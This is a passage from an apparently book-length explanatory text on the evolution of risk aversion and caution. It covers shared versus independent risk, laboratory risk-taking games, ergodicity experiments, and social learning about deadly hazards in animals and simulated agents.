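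If each individual instead has its own luck, with the same odds, and everyone takes the first action, about 60% succeed in every generation and the population multiplies by a steady 1.8. After 50 generations, it is about 3,325 times as large as the best population whose members all share the same luck. Ruixun Zhang, who worked with Brennan and Lo on a later study, told MIT Sloan that with independent risks "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us."

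Most dangers are partly shared among the members of a lineage. To find a large lineage's long-run growth, we take the arithmetic mean over its members within each year and then the geometric mean over the years. Rare shared disasters therefore reduce a lineage's growth by more than they raise each member's chance of dying. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, consider a catastrophe that strikes in 1% of years and kills 97% of the population. It raises an individual's chance of dying in any year by about 1 percentage point, but it slows the lineage's long-run growth by about 3.5% a year.

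Unknown odds can also turn independent risks into shared ones. Suppose every member of a lineage bets on red when drawing a ball from an urn, and winners leave 3 offspring and losers none. If half the balls are red, the lineage multiplies by 1.5 each generation. If the urn is equally likely to be 90% or 10% red, and its mix changes every generation, the lineage multiplies by 2.7 or 0.3. Each member still has an even chance of winning, but the geometric mean of the growth rate is 0.9, so the lineage dies out. Raiffa's coin toss solves this problem too, because half the members then bet on black and the lineage multiplies by 1.5 whatever the mix. The example shows only that an inherited dislike of unknown odds could have begun this way.

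### When selection favours fatal exploration

A behaviour that helps a lineage grow can kill many of its members. Suppose that animals that explore have an even chance of leaving 3 offspring or dying before they breed, and that animals that stay at home leave 1.2 on average. If the deaths are independent, a large lineage of explorers multiplies by about 1.5 each generation and outgrows the cautious lineage, even though about half the explorers die before breeding.

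If the explorers all die in the same years, a lineage made up entirely of explorers soon ends. But a lineage in which one animal in six explores multiplies by 1.5 in good years and 1.0 in bad ones, a geometric mean of 1.22, so it still slightly outgrows a lineage that never explores. An animal that cared only about its own survival would stay at home in both cases.

These calculations assume a large number of explorers. A lineage that begins with a single explorer dies out about 62% of the time, even if deaths are independent, because it may lose all its members while it is still small. With ten explorers at the start, the chance falls to less than 1%. The arithmetic mean therefore makes dangerous exploration look much better than it is for a small group.

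### From lineages to human attitudes

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), the economist Arthur Robson used the difference between shared and independent risk to explain human attitudes to risk. He showed that selection favours individuals who have the most offspring on average in a constant environment, but favours those who dislike shared risks more than independent ones in a varying environment. These individuals may even choose a gamble that looks worse in every respect. For example, an independent gamble on 2.9 or 0.1 offspring is worse for the individual than type A's shared gamble on 3 or 0.2, but its long-run growth factor is 1.5, compared with 0.77 for the shared gamble.

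Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, likewise found that selection produces risk aversion when risks are shared and indifference to risk when they are independent.

Brennan and Lo's model could also explain probability matching. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, many people guess heads about 60% of the time. This makes them right only 52% of the time, while always guessing heads would make them right 60% of the time. But if only those who guessed correctly had offspring and everyone faced the same toss, a lineage that always guessed heads would die out the first time the coin landed tails.

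Brennan and Lo also try to explain why people tend to avoid gambles over gains but accept them over losses. Most of their business students preferred a sure $240,000 to a 25% chance of $1 million, but nearly all preferred a 75% chance of losing $1 million to a sure loss of $750,000. These choices were hypothetical, and the pattern did not appear with smaller sums. In the model, people below a subsistence level of wealth have no children, and above some higher level, extra wealth no longer increases the number of children. Someone close to subsistence may therefore do best to gamble, like a bird that would otherwise starve overnight. This part of the explanation relies mainly on how wealth affects the number of children, so it would work even if everyone's risks were independent.

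A mixed lineage might also explain why people differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) found that a population grows fastest when its members have a range of attitudes to shared risk. In the example with types A and B, the boldest 27% would take the gamble and the rest would refuse it.

### Objections to the models

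In the yearly examples, each generation breeds all at once. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, model a population in which births and deaths happen continuously. Suppose such a population grows at 10% a year in good conditions, shrinks at 2% a year in bad ones, and spends half its time in each. If age does not affect births or deaths, its long-run growth rate is 4%, the same as under constant average conditions, so selection does not favour extra caution about shared risk. In the model, selection still favours extra caution about sudden disasters because they kill a large share of the population at once.

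Real animals also have to mature before they can breed. *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) showed that the distinction between shared and independent risk generally returns when a model accounts for age. Shared risk does not always slow population growth, though, because under some conditions variation in the fertility of young adults speeds it up.

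Competition can also favour gambling. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size* found that whether evolution favours gambling depends partly on how a population's parents are selected. If only the top few individuals breed, an average result produces no more offspring than a terrible one, so a gamble may be the only way to reproduce.

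In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 randomly generated strategies for choosing between gambles. Risk-seeking strategies tended to win. According to Wu and Pulcu, these strategies tracked the difference in value between the options more precisely and so made fewer poor choices. Strategies reproduced according to the average value of their choices, so no run of bad luck could wipe one out. The simulations show what selection may favour when good and bad luck average out, and do not contradict the case for caution about shared disasters.

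The philosopher Jack Vromen objects that Robson overlooks useful ideas from other evolutionary research, such as work on specialized mental mechanisms and simple rules of thumb. One such mechanism is rats' readiness to associate illness with taste, which requires no general attitude to risk.

### Do people dislike shared risk more?

Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested Robson's prediction directly in 2024. In the experiment, as Robson and Robalino describe it, participants stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. Participants earned money for each box if the laser passed above the stack, and nothing if it hit. People playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average, while someone indifferent to risk would stack 25.

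In one version, a participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and one laser decided everyone's payoff. Participants took less risk than when they played alone, although their own odds were the same. The difference was about as large as the usual difference in risk-taking between men and women. Participants were also more cautious in a second version, where they chose only for themselves but shared the laser with 30 others, so reluctance to gamble with other people's money is unlikely to be the only reason. In a third version, their stack hung from the ceiling, so they tended to win when the others lost, and the extra caution disappeared.

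This is good evidence that some people dislike sharing a risk, but it doesn't show why. Someone who enjoys doing better than others would also prefer to win when the others lose. Only 31 people shared the risk, and nobody's chances of having children depended on it.

Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, suggest that an evolved dislike of shared risk helps explain why people invest so little in the stock market, where a crash hurts many investors at once. But people might also avoid shares because crashes often come when their jobs are in danger.

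### A simpler explanation

Much caution makes sense even if risks are independent. Suppose an animal can raise 1 offspring on 1 unit of food, 2 on 4 units and 3 on 9 units. An even chance of 1 or 9 units gives it an average of 5 units but only 2 offspring, the same as a sure 4 units. The animal should therefore prefer any sure amount above 4 units to the gamble.

An animal that dies also loses the offspring it would have had later. A cautious animal that raises 1 offspring a year for five years raises 5 in total. A bolder one that raises 1.3 a year but has a 20% chance of dying after each breeding season would raise only about 4.4 on average over the same five years. Selection would favour caution here even without bad years that hit the whole lineage.

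To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare shared and independent risks that are equally dangerous for each individual. If caution evolved only because it helps individuals survive, animals should treat the two risks alike, whereas bet-hedging predicts more caution about the shared risk. The experiments with juncos and macaques did not make this comparison. When Caraco's well-fed juncos chose the steady dish, each bird's risk was independent of the others', so bet-hedging does little to explain their choice. The coral reef fish that became more cautious after smelling predators were also more likely to survive, and this individual benefit is enough to explain why such caution would evolve.

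## How people behave when one loss ends everything

In the two-choice example, someone who tried the unknown option could at worst earn nothing on that try, and could then go back to the known one. Now suppose the first try of the unknown option kills the chooser with probability q, and the chooser then forfeits everything. Otherwise the option pays 1 or nothing as before, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

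Trying the unknown option first was worth 1.083 on average, against 1 for taking the known option twice. The chooser now has to survive to collect that 1.083, so exploring pays only if

(1 − q) × 1.083 > 1

which requires q to be below about 7.7%. With three choices the limit is 10%.

A longer future gives the chooser more chances to use what they learn, but the limit never rises above 20%. Over a very long future, a few wasted tries barely reduce the average reward, and a survivor ends up with the better option. That is equally likely to be the known option, which yields 0.5 per choice, or the unknown one, which yields 0.75 on average when it is better. A survivor therefore averages 0.625 per choice, so exploring is worthwhile only if 0.625 × (1 − q) is more than 0.5, which means q must be below 20%.

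The highest acceptable chance of death is much lower for someone who already has a good option. If the known option gives a reward 90% of the time, someone who tries the alternative and survives averages 0.905 rewards per choice, so even a 0.6% chance of death is too high.

An exploration bonus that depends only on uncertainty about the success rate does not account for any of this. With two choices left, the bonus is 0.056 whether q is zero or 50%. When enough choices remain, it favors the unknown option even if the known one succeeds 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes that death is no worse than earning nothing from then on, so anyone with other reasons to live should accept even less danger.

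Researchers can't expose people to a real chance of death, so they use games in which one bad result ends a round.

### Balloons and playing cards

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player clicks to inflate a balloon on a screen and earns money with each pump. The player can stop and bank the money at any time, but loses that balloon's money if it bursts first. *Risky decision-making after exposure to a food-choice task in excess weight adolescents* describes a version in which the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, and players know only that it will burst at some point.

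Someone who plans to make n pumps gets paid, on average, for

n × (1 − n ÷ 128)

of them. The best plan is 64 pumps, which pays for 32. People typically stop too early, as Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) note in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*. This costs less than one might think, since a plan of 32 pumps still pays for 24. Players who never go beyond 32 also never find out how many of their balloons would have lasted longer. But they don't know the odds when they start, so stopping early may be a reasonable guess or a deliberate way to limit risk.

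The Columbia Card Task uses 32 face-down cards. Most add points, but a loss card ends the round and subtracts a large penalty. Players know the odds because at the start of each round they see the value of a win card, the size of the penalty and the number of loss cards (Kapadia, Tang and John, 2026, *Jokers in the deck*). In an example from *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking*, a player turns over ten cards worth 30 points each, then hits a loss card worth −750 and finishes the round with −450.

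To earn the most on average, a player should turn over another card as long as

win cards left × points per win card > loss cards left × penalty

With one loss card in the example, the left side starts at 31 × 30 = 930, which is more than 750. The two sides are equal after six win cards, so the player should have stopped there. The game usually varies the points (10 or 30), the penalty (250 or 750) and the number of loss cards (one or three). The best number of cards averages about five across these eight combinations, ranging from zero in four of them to 23 in the most generous.

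People turn over many more cards than the number that gives the best average payoff. In *Confounding dynamic risk taking propensity with a momentum prognostic strategy*, participants who had to name a number in advance chose 13.2 cards on average, and those who turned cards one at a time reached 27. *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers* notes that the loss cards always came last in the original one-at-a-time version, so the figure of 27 may be misleading. But even 13 cards is more than twice the number with the best average payoff, if the rounds used the usual settings.

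People look too cautious in the balloon game and too bold in the card game. They may be choosing a moderate number of pumps or cards in both, which is too low when the best choice is 64 pumps out of 128 and too high when it is about five cards out of 32. Neither game can ruin a player. A burst balloon costs only the money earned on that balloon. A loss card can cost more than the round has earned, but the next round starts from zero.

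### Staying above a line

Schulz and colleagues studied how people search for better options when searching is risky. In their first experiment, 61 people used a slider to choose among 21 positions on a line, where neighbouring positions gave similar numbers of points. A red line marked the minimum score, and any result below it ended the round. Players started from one position they knew was safe, but 55% to 80% of all positions were unsafe.

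The rule that best predicted their choices ranks each position by its chance of being safe:

chance of being safe = Φ((estimated value − minimum) ÷ estimation uncertainty)

Suppose the minimum is 50. One position has an estimated value of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and another has an estimated value of 65 with a standard deviation of 15. A player who adds an exploration bonus of one standard deviation to each estimate prefers the second, by 80 to 65. But the first is 98% likely to be safe and the second only 84%, so a player who follows the safety rule chooses the first, even though the second has the higher estimated value.

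The preference for the well-known position should reverse when both estimated values fall below the minimum. If both were 45, the well-known position would have a 16% chance of being safe and the uncertain one 37%, so the player should choose the uncertain one, just as a bird should gamble when an average meal would not keep it alive overnight. A general dislike of uncertainty, modelled as a fixed penalty, would favour the well-known position whether the estimates were above or below the minimum, and it predicted people's choices less well.

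A careful explorer can also choose safe positions that are likely to reveal other safe ones nearby. Players were good at staying safe, but those in the first experiment tended to avoid such positions, and those in a second experiment only slightly favoured them.

In the second experiment, 62 people clicked tiles on a grid of 121. Half of the rounds had a minimum score, and falling below it could end the round. People scored higher in these rounds. In the safe rounds, they explored more of the grid and landed on more poor tiles, so the danger seems to have kept them from exploring too much in such short rounds.

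### Starving on a screen

Korn and Bach (2015), in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, asked 22 students to choose between places to look for food. In one option, the player starts with 2 energy points and each day uses 1 and has a 40% chance of finding 3. A player who finds nothing on the first two days starves, which happens 36% of the time. Otherwise the player ends the third day with 2, 5 or 8 points. The average is about 2.5, with starvation counted as zero.

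Starving meant only that the player won nothing from that trial, and average winnings already account for this. A player trying to earn as much as possible would have no further reason to avoid starving, but the students did avoid it. The best model of their choices combined average winnings with a separate penalty for the chance of starving, and models with such a penalty fit best for 11 of the 22 students.

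The students also saw the same gambles as spins of a casino wheel, with no mention of food. They still avoided the chance of getting nothing, but less strongly. The starvation story may have made them more careful, but everyone played the casino version first, so practice could also have contributed to the difference. Since people avoided zero even in the casino version, some of what looks like fear of starvation is probably just a dislike of winning nothing.

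*Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (Korn and Bach, 2018) describes a later game that paid players only for surviving, which meant having any energy left after five days. Each day a player could wait and lose 1 point, or look for food and lose 2 points if the search failed.

The right choice depends on how much energy is left. On the last day, a player with 2 points is certain to survive by waiting, so foraging is not worth the risk even with a 60% chance of finding food. A player with 1 point will starve by waiting, so foraging is better even with a 10% chance. But the chance of finding food that day, which does not take energy into account, predicted people's choices best. The optimal plan explained some of the remaining choices, and people took longer to decide when it conflicted with the choice based on that chance alone.

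### When caution means certain failure

Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition under Changing Risk Pressure*, gave 18 people blocks of eight choices and a target for each block. Players who missed the target lost all their points from that block. Each choice was between a likely small win and an unlikely large one. The researchers measured how much pressure a player was under to gamble:

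risk pressure = (target − points so far) ÷ choices left

Suppose a player needs 60 more points from two choices. The safer option gives 25 points 90% of the time, and the riskier one gives 60 points 30% of the time. The safer option is worth more on average (22.5 points against 18), but taking it twice yields at most 50 points, which is too few. A player who takes the riskier option twice has a 51% chance of reaching 60.

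People preferred the safer option by default but gambled more as the pressure rose. They were somewhat more cautious than a nearly optimal strategy, even when they needed to gamble. Their behaviour fits the energy-budget rule better than most animals' behaviour does, perhaps because the screen showed them exactly what they needed and how many choices they had left.

### Gambles that multiply

Losses can also ruin someone gradually. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a coin toss that either raises a player's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The average result is a gain of 5%, but a player who keeps betting everything loses about 5% per toss in the long run. Similarly, a lineage can die out despite a high average number of offspring. If each toss instead added or subtracted a fixed sum, the ordinary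 average would be the right guide.

Meder and colleagues tested whether people adjust to this difference. On one day, 18 people learned how nine abstract images each added or subtracted a fixed amount of money. On another day, they learned how nine different images each multiplied their money by a fixed factor. They then chose between gambles, each offering an even chance of one of two images. People were close to indifferent to risk when the images added or subtracted money and much more cautious when the images multiplied it, which is roughly how they should behave to make their money grow fastest.

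Critics pointed out that the two days differed in other ways. Players couldn't see their wealth or the results of their gambles while choosing, so they may have had different ideas of how rich they were. The researchers also kept wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner during learning, which affected the two days differently.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, fixed these problems in a larger, preregistered experiment. Players saw their wealth change after every gamble. On a scale where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 is best for multiplying gambles, the group scored 0.10 with adding gambles and 1.06 with multiplying ones. All 58 players moved in the predicted direction, but the statistical method pulled each person's score towards the group's, so the players may differ more than their scores suggest.

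A simpler explanation remains possible. The nine images were roughly evenly spaced in both sessions, by amount when they added money and by percentage when they multiplied it. Suppose a player only remembers how the images rank from worst (1) to best (9), and picks the pair with the higher total rank. Offered images 2 and 9 or images 5 and 7, this player always takes the second pair:

| Session | Images 2 and 9, average result | Images 5 and 7, average result |
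|---|---|---|
| Adding | +68 points | +81 points |
| Multiplying | × 1.37 | × 1.23 |

In the adding session, choosing the second pair looks risk-neutral, because that pair has the higher average. In the multiplying session, the same choice looks cautious, because the second pair has a lower average but faster long-run growth (1.21 per gamble against 1.12). The player's attitude to risk therefore seems to change between sessions, even though they make the same choice in both. Researchers could rule this out by spacing the images unevenly.

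The theory behind the experiments, which its supporters call ergodicity economics, is also disputed. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that it is an old rule for maximizing growth with a new justification, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. The theory's supporters replied that Ford and Kay had misunderstood it. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism was still unanswered.

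These experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to the risk of sudden ruin. Even the worst image in Skjold and colleagues' multiplying session left players with 43% of their wealth, and players could not lose their own money.

### From games to real danger

A player who "starves" goes on to the next trial, and in Schulz and colleagues' experiments the whole bonus was at most a dollar. People are cautious in such games even though so little is at stake. They may be applying habits that make sense where losses are final, as Korn and Bach suggest, but they may also dislike failing at a game.

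Some evidence links behaviour in the games to behaviour outside them. In a large comparison of risk measures cited by *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, the balloon task agreed better than any other behavioural test with people's reports of their own risk-taking. *Effects of cannabidiol on risky decision-making and autonomic function in alcohol use disorder* notes that people who turn over more cards also report more delinquency. But both findings rely on self-reports, and most of the risks involved are not deadly.

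Livestock herders face something closer to real ruin. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* describes herders who keep both goats and camels, although goat herds grow three times as fast, even counting the many goats that die in droughts. Once the herders are rich enough, they switch heavily towards camels. This resembles how the players gambled when they were short of points and played safe when they had enough, but herders may have other reasons to want camels.

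The games are probably better evidence of which way people change their behaviour than of how much they change it. People respond to a threshold that ends the game, and whether they gamble depends partly on which side of it they expect to land. Researchers cannot work out from a burst balloon in a game how large a chance of death the same person would accept.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

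Most of these games also tell players the odds of disaster, or at least that one is coming. People often have to learn about danger from experience instead, and Korn and Bach note that rare events then tend to influence choices less.

One reason is that most people haven't seen the rare event. If an activity ends in disaster 1% of the time, 61% of people who try it 50 times will have had no disaster. If everyone judges the danger by how often disaster has happened to them, these people will put it at zero and the other 39% will put it at 2% or more. The average estimate is correct, but most people underestimate the danger.

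A cautious starting belief can prevent this. Using the same rule as for success rates in the bandit example, someone with 50 safe tries would estimate the danger at 1 ÷ 52, or about 1.9%, which is higher than the true figure.

The one-at-a-time card game may show how a record without losses can mislead people. Players knew the deck contained loss cards. But when those cards always came last, players could turn over many cards in every round without drawing a loss, which would have encouraged them to continue.

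Korn and Bach suggest that people may not underweight the risk of starvation in this way, but their experiment can't show this because players saw the odds on the screen and never learned the results of their choices. Many experiments on learning from experience do show people results, but they let people sample each option as often as they like before a choice that counts. *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty* leaves open whether people search in the same way when the search itself has consequences.

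The problem is worse with a deadly hazard. If 1,000 people each set out to try something 50 times, and each try has a 1% chance of killing them, about 395 will die. The roughly 605 survivors will each remember 50 safe tries, just as they would if it were harmless.

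## Learning about danger from others

In the last example, 395 of the 1,000 people died. If the same 1,000 people had taken turns and watched each other, they could have stopped after the first death, which would probably have come within the first 300 tries. Only one person would have died. Biologists use the term "social learning" for learning from other animals and "individual learning" for learning from one's own trials.

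Others can learn from a death only if someone notices it and connects it with its cause. If a poison takes three days to work, everyone may have taken it before the first victim falls ill.

### What survivors can teach

Suppose 100 foragers split evenly between two mushrooms. The brown one is harmless and gives 6 units of food. The red one gives 8 but kills 40% of those who eat it. After the meal, 50 brown-eaters and 30 red-eaters are alive, and a newcomer has to choose a mushroom:

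| What the newcomer does | Chance of choosing red |
|---|---|
| Copies a survivor picked at random | 37.5% |
| Copies a survivor who got the most food | 100% |
| Counts the dead as having got nothing | 0% |

The newcomer can ask only survivors, and all those who ate the red mushroom got 8 units and came to no harm. This is survivorship bias. Counting those who died lowers the red mushroom's average to 4.8 units, below the brown mushroom's.

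Copying random survivors helps a little because individuals that have died can't be copied. If each new group of 100 does this, the number of red-eaters falls from 50 to about 38, then 26, then 18. A population can therefore give up a deadly food without any of its members learning that it is deadly.

### Copying more when trying is dangerous

According to the costly information hypothesis, animals should copy others more when learning for themselves is harder or more dangerous. Webster and Laland (2008), in *Social Learning Strategies and Predation Risk*, tested this by giving minnows a choice between a feeding patch that other fish had demonstrated and one they had not, under a simulated low, indirect or high risk of predation. In one experiment the minnows knew nothing about the patches, and in another their own experience contradicted the demonstrators. In both experiments, the minnows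 spent more time in the demonstrated patch when the risk was high than when it was low. However, frightened fish may simply prefer a place where they have seen other fish, regardless of the food there.

In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tested whether generations of danger favour fish that copy more, as might happen if danger makes copying useful. They found no sign of this. They used guppies whose ancestors had lived with a real predator for three generations, with only about 19% surviving each time. The ancestors of the control fish had seen and smelled the predator from safety. The researchers showed 50 females a video of a fish taking food from under a blue or a black disc, and then let them choose a disc.

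Among the control fish that learned the task, those that had watched a video of a fish choosing the wrong disc needed 1.8 times as many trials as those that had watched a correct choice. The video made no clear difference to the predator-selected guppies, which may have ignored it or been quicker to drop bad information. The groups compared had only 8 to 11 fish each. The task also involved no danger, so guppies that rely on themselves in safety could still follow others when a predator is near.

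### Rats and a companion's breath

Bennett Galef let "demonstrator" rats eat cocoa-flavoured chow and then meet young "observer" rats away from the food. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes how the observers later preferred cocoa chow to cinnamon chow. *Social Transmission of Avoidance Behavior under Situational Change* explains that rats seem to link the smell of the food with a substance in the other rat's breath. The observer therefore learns, without tasting the food, that another rat has eaten it and is still alive.

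Rats are much worse at learning from each other what to avoid than what to eat. In Galef's experiments, rats often failed to learn to avoid a food when a companion had fallen ill after eating it. *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration* describes rats that were made ill after eating a food that a companion had already eaten. They went on following the food choices of that companion, and of other rats, as much as before. Young rats also look for food where they see adults, and a dead adult attracts them in much the same way as a living one.

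This may do little harm with a fast poison, because a rat that dies at the bait does not carry its smell back to the colony. A slow poison is more dangerous because a rat that has eaten it may smell of the bait for some time before it looks ill, which could encourage the rest of the colony to eat the bait too.

### New objects in company

Company can also change how an animal reacts to something new when none of the others know any more about it. Allaert, Knoch and colleagues (2025), in *Neophobia across social contexts in juvenile herring gulls*, raised 54 gulls from eggs and tested each one alone and in a group of four or five. A plate of fish stood in front of either a familiar object or a new one. The table gives the typical time before a gull started to eat:

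| | Familiar object | New object |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.2 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| In a group | 3.0 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Gulls alone with a new object ate nothing in 24 tests, compared with 2 tests for gulls in groups. Allaert and colleagues think that gulls feel safer in a group because they share the risk. If a predator attacks five birds and catches one, each bird has a one in five chance of being the victim. Competition for the fish might also have overcome some of their fear, but it does not explain why gulls in groups stayed longer near the new object than near the familiar one (112 seconds compared with 80).

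Other birds behave differently. Ravens and crows approached new objects more slowly with a companion than alone, perhaps because each was waiting for the other to go first. Zebra finches were faster in company in one study and slower in others. Gouldian finches became bolder with a bold partner and shyer with a shy one.

### Rogers' paradox

If every animal waits for another to go first, nobody learns anything. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying in general has this problem. Mesoudi's *Model 18*, a programming tutorial, gives a version with simple numbers. Every animal has a fitness of 1, plus another 1 if it behaves correctly. An individual learner finds the correct behaviour half the time and pays 0.2 for trying, so its average fitness is

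1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3

A copier incurs no penalty and does what a random member of the previous generation did. In one generation in ten, the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong.

The first copier in a population of individual learners is right 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5) and has an average fitness of 1.45, so copiers spread. But then more of them copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. Once copiers make up about 83% of the population, they are right only 30% of the time and their fitness falls to 1.3, the same as that of individual learners, so the population is no better off than before anyone copied. If the 0.2 in fitness that individual learners lose by learning for themselves represents the danger of a trial, copying has prevented most of the dangerous trials, but the animals lose as much by acting on outdated information as they gain by avoiding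 those trials.

Animals can escape the paradox by copying selectively. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a "critical social learner", which copies first and tries for itself only if the copied behaviour fails. With the same numbers, a population of critical learners is right 91% of the time and has an average fitness of 1.87. About 18% of its members try for themselves in an average generation, almost the same share as in Rogers' mixed population (17%). Critical learners do much better because they try for themselves only after copying has failed.

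Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, compared critical learners with animals that try for themselves first and copy only if that fails. In their simulations, both strategies could resolve the paradox, although indiscriminate copying beat both under some conditions. When animals lived and learned among their neighbours, indiscriminate copying could spread while making the population worse off than if none of them had copied.

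Whether an animal copies or tries first matters more when a trial can kill, because an animal that tries first and dies cannot copy afterwards. Critical learners also need a safe way to find out that a copied behaviour no longer works, because someone who has copied a neighbour's choice of mushroom may find out by being poisoned.

### A tournament for copying strategies

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) offered €10,000 for the best strategy for combining copying with individual learning. Entrants programmed agents to play a bandit with 100 options whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could discover the payoff of a random new option, observe what another agent was doing, or use an option it already knew, and only the last of these earned anything. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

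Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's *discountmachine* won the tournament, which had 104 entries. It learned almost entirely by observing, although observing took as long as discovering and was less accurate. In the first stage, observers learned no new option from 53% of all observations, mostly because they already knew the one they saw. Yet when the organizers rewrote *discountmachine* to learn only by discovery, it finished last in the final.

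Observing others worked because agents usually used the best option they knew. Suppose the average payoff is 1 and payoffs are distributed as in the tournament. A random discovery is then worth 1 on average, while the better of two options is worth 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. Copiers benefited from this selection without having to judge the agents they copied. When the organizers removed the selection, copying did badly.

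*Discountmachine* also gave less weight to old information:

expected payoff = remembered payoff × (1 − p)ⁿ + average payoff × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Here p is the estimated chance that an option's payoff changes in any round, and n is the number of rounds since the agent learned that payoff. If p is 0.1 and the average payoff across options is 2, an option with a learned payoff of 10 has an expected payoff of 6.7 after five rounds and 3.0 after twenty.

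We can learn little about deadly choices from the tournament, because every agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round whatever it did. If some options had been like the red mushroom, copying the highest payoffs would have spread them. The best strategies also depended on other agents to explore. Strategies that ranked higher tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone in a population used them.

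### Watching others die

People learn about many dangers from others. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) cites evidence that children in different cultures learn especially well from others about dangerous animals, and that phobias rarely start with a person's own bad experience. People who learn to fear snakes by watching others show signs of preparedness, as did monkeys that learned the fear from films. In the Congo basin, hunter-gatherer children under five learn mainly from their parents, and older children learn more from other people.

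Lindström and colleagues simulated how such learning might evolve together with prepared fears. In each round, 100 agents chose among ten options that gave between 0 and 20 units of food. Up to seven were deadly, and choosing one killed the agent half the time. All agents learned from their own rewards. Mutations let some also watch another agent's result, pass their estimates to their offspring, or both. Other genes gave agents an inborn liking or dislike for particular options.

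Agents that learned only from their own rewards and their parents suffered from survivorship bias. An agent with no information valued each option at 10. If it chose a potentially deadly option, received 20 units and survived, its estimate for that option rose to 13 and its offspring inherited this figure, but if it died, it passed on nothing. Agents that watched others could also learn from deaths, which the model treated as a reward of −1,000. Seeing a single death lowered an agent's estimate from 10 to −293, and its offspring could inherit the lower estimate.

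Agents that both watched others and learned from their parents usually took over when rewards changed over time, but inborn preferences evolved as well. These preferences made agents less likely to die, but agents also collected less food because they stuck to options that were no longer the best. When the dangers themselves changed, inborn preferences helped little and social learning became more important. The researchers could include only one deadly option in this version, because populations collapsed when there were more.

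In the model, conditions were ideal for social learning. Agents could copy accurately and without penalty, and they always knew which choice had killed the agent they were watching. Galef's rats could smell what a sick companion had eaten but still often failed to avoid it.

### False alarms and old information

Animals also see others flee when there is no danger. According to The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*, over half of the alarm responses in greylag goose flocks are false, as are more than three-quarters of those by semipalmated sandpipers and willow tits. In *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals*, Gray and Webster (2023) point out that animals waste energy on false alarms and lose food, sleep and chances to mate. But even if three alarms in four are false, fleeing is still the better choice when ignoring a real predator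 does more than four times as much harm as fleeing.

Some animals limit false alarms by fleeing only when several others do. Suppose each of ten birds has a 2% chance of taking fright at nothing in a given minute, and a 60% chance of noticing a real predator. If the flock leaves whenever one bird does, it has an 18% chance of a false alarm each minute. If it waits for two, the chance falls to 1.6%, and the flock still detects 99.8% of predators. This works only if the birds make their mistakes independently, and waiting for a second bird delays escape. Wild reef fish often flee when there is no threat, but Florida Atlantic University's *Wild Animals Stop the Spread of Socially Transmitted Misinformation* reports that these escapes rarely spread to more than a few fish.

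Old information can mislead a group for longer. In an experiment described by Vila-Pouca and colleagues, researchers trained guppies to take a long route to food and then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. The group kept using the long route after all the trained fish had gone. Fish that had followed trained companions also learned the short route more slowly than fish that had no companions to follow.

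A mistaken fear could last even longer than a guppy's habit of taking the long route. The guppy may come across the short route by accident, but a group that always avoids a place is in the pessimist's trap, because none of its members ever find out that the place has become safe.

### The trials that remain

How many trials copying can replace depends on how quickly the world changes. With the numbers from Rogers' model, the share of critical learners that still have to try for themselves is:

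| Chance that the environment changes in a generation | Share that try for themselves |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |

These figures are based on the assumption that an animal survives copying a behaviour that has become wrong, so they are optimistic for deadly hazards. Some individuals also have to try new things first and check occasionally whether old dangers have passed.

One trial can be worth far more to a group than to a single animal. Suppose a group avoids a valley that is now 90% likely to be safe and would otherwise kill any visitor. A lone animal should go there only if the food is worth more than 11% of the value of its life. If 100 animals can watch one scout and follow it safely, the trial benefits the group as a whole when the food is worth 0.11% of that value to each of them. But the scout takes all the risk and gets no more food than the others, so each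 animal does better if another goes first.

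## Models of caution: prior beliefs, risk objectives and avoidance systems

An animal with no others to watch has to decide how close to go to a new object and how long to stay. Researchers have modelled its caution in three ways. The animal may expect harm, give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or have a separate fear system that makes it withdraw even when its other calculations favour approaching.

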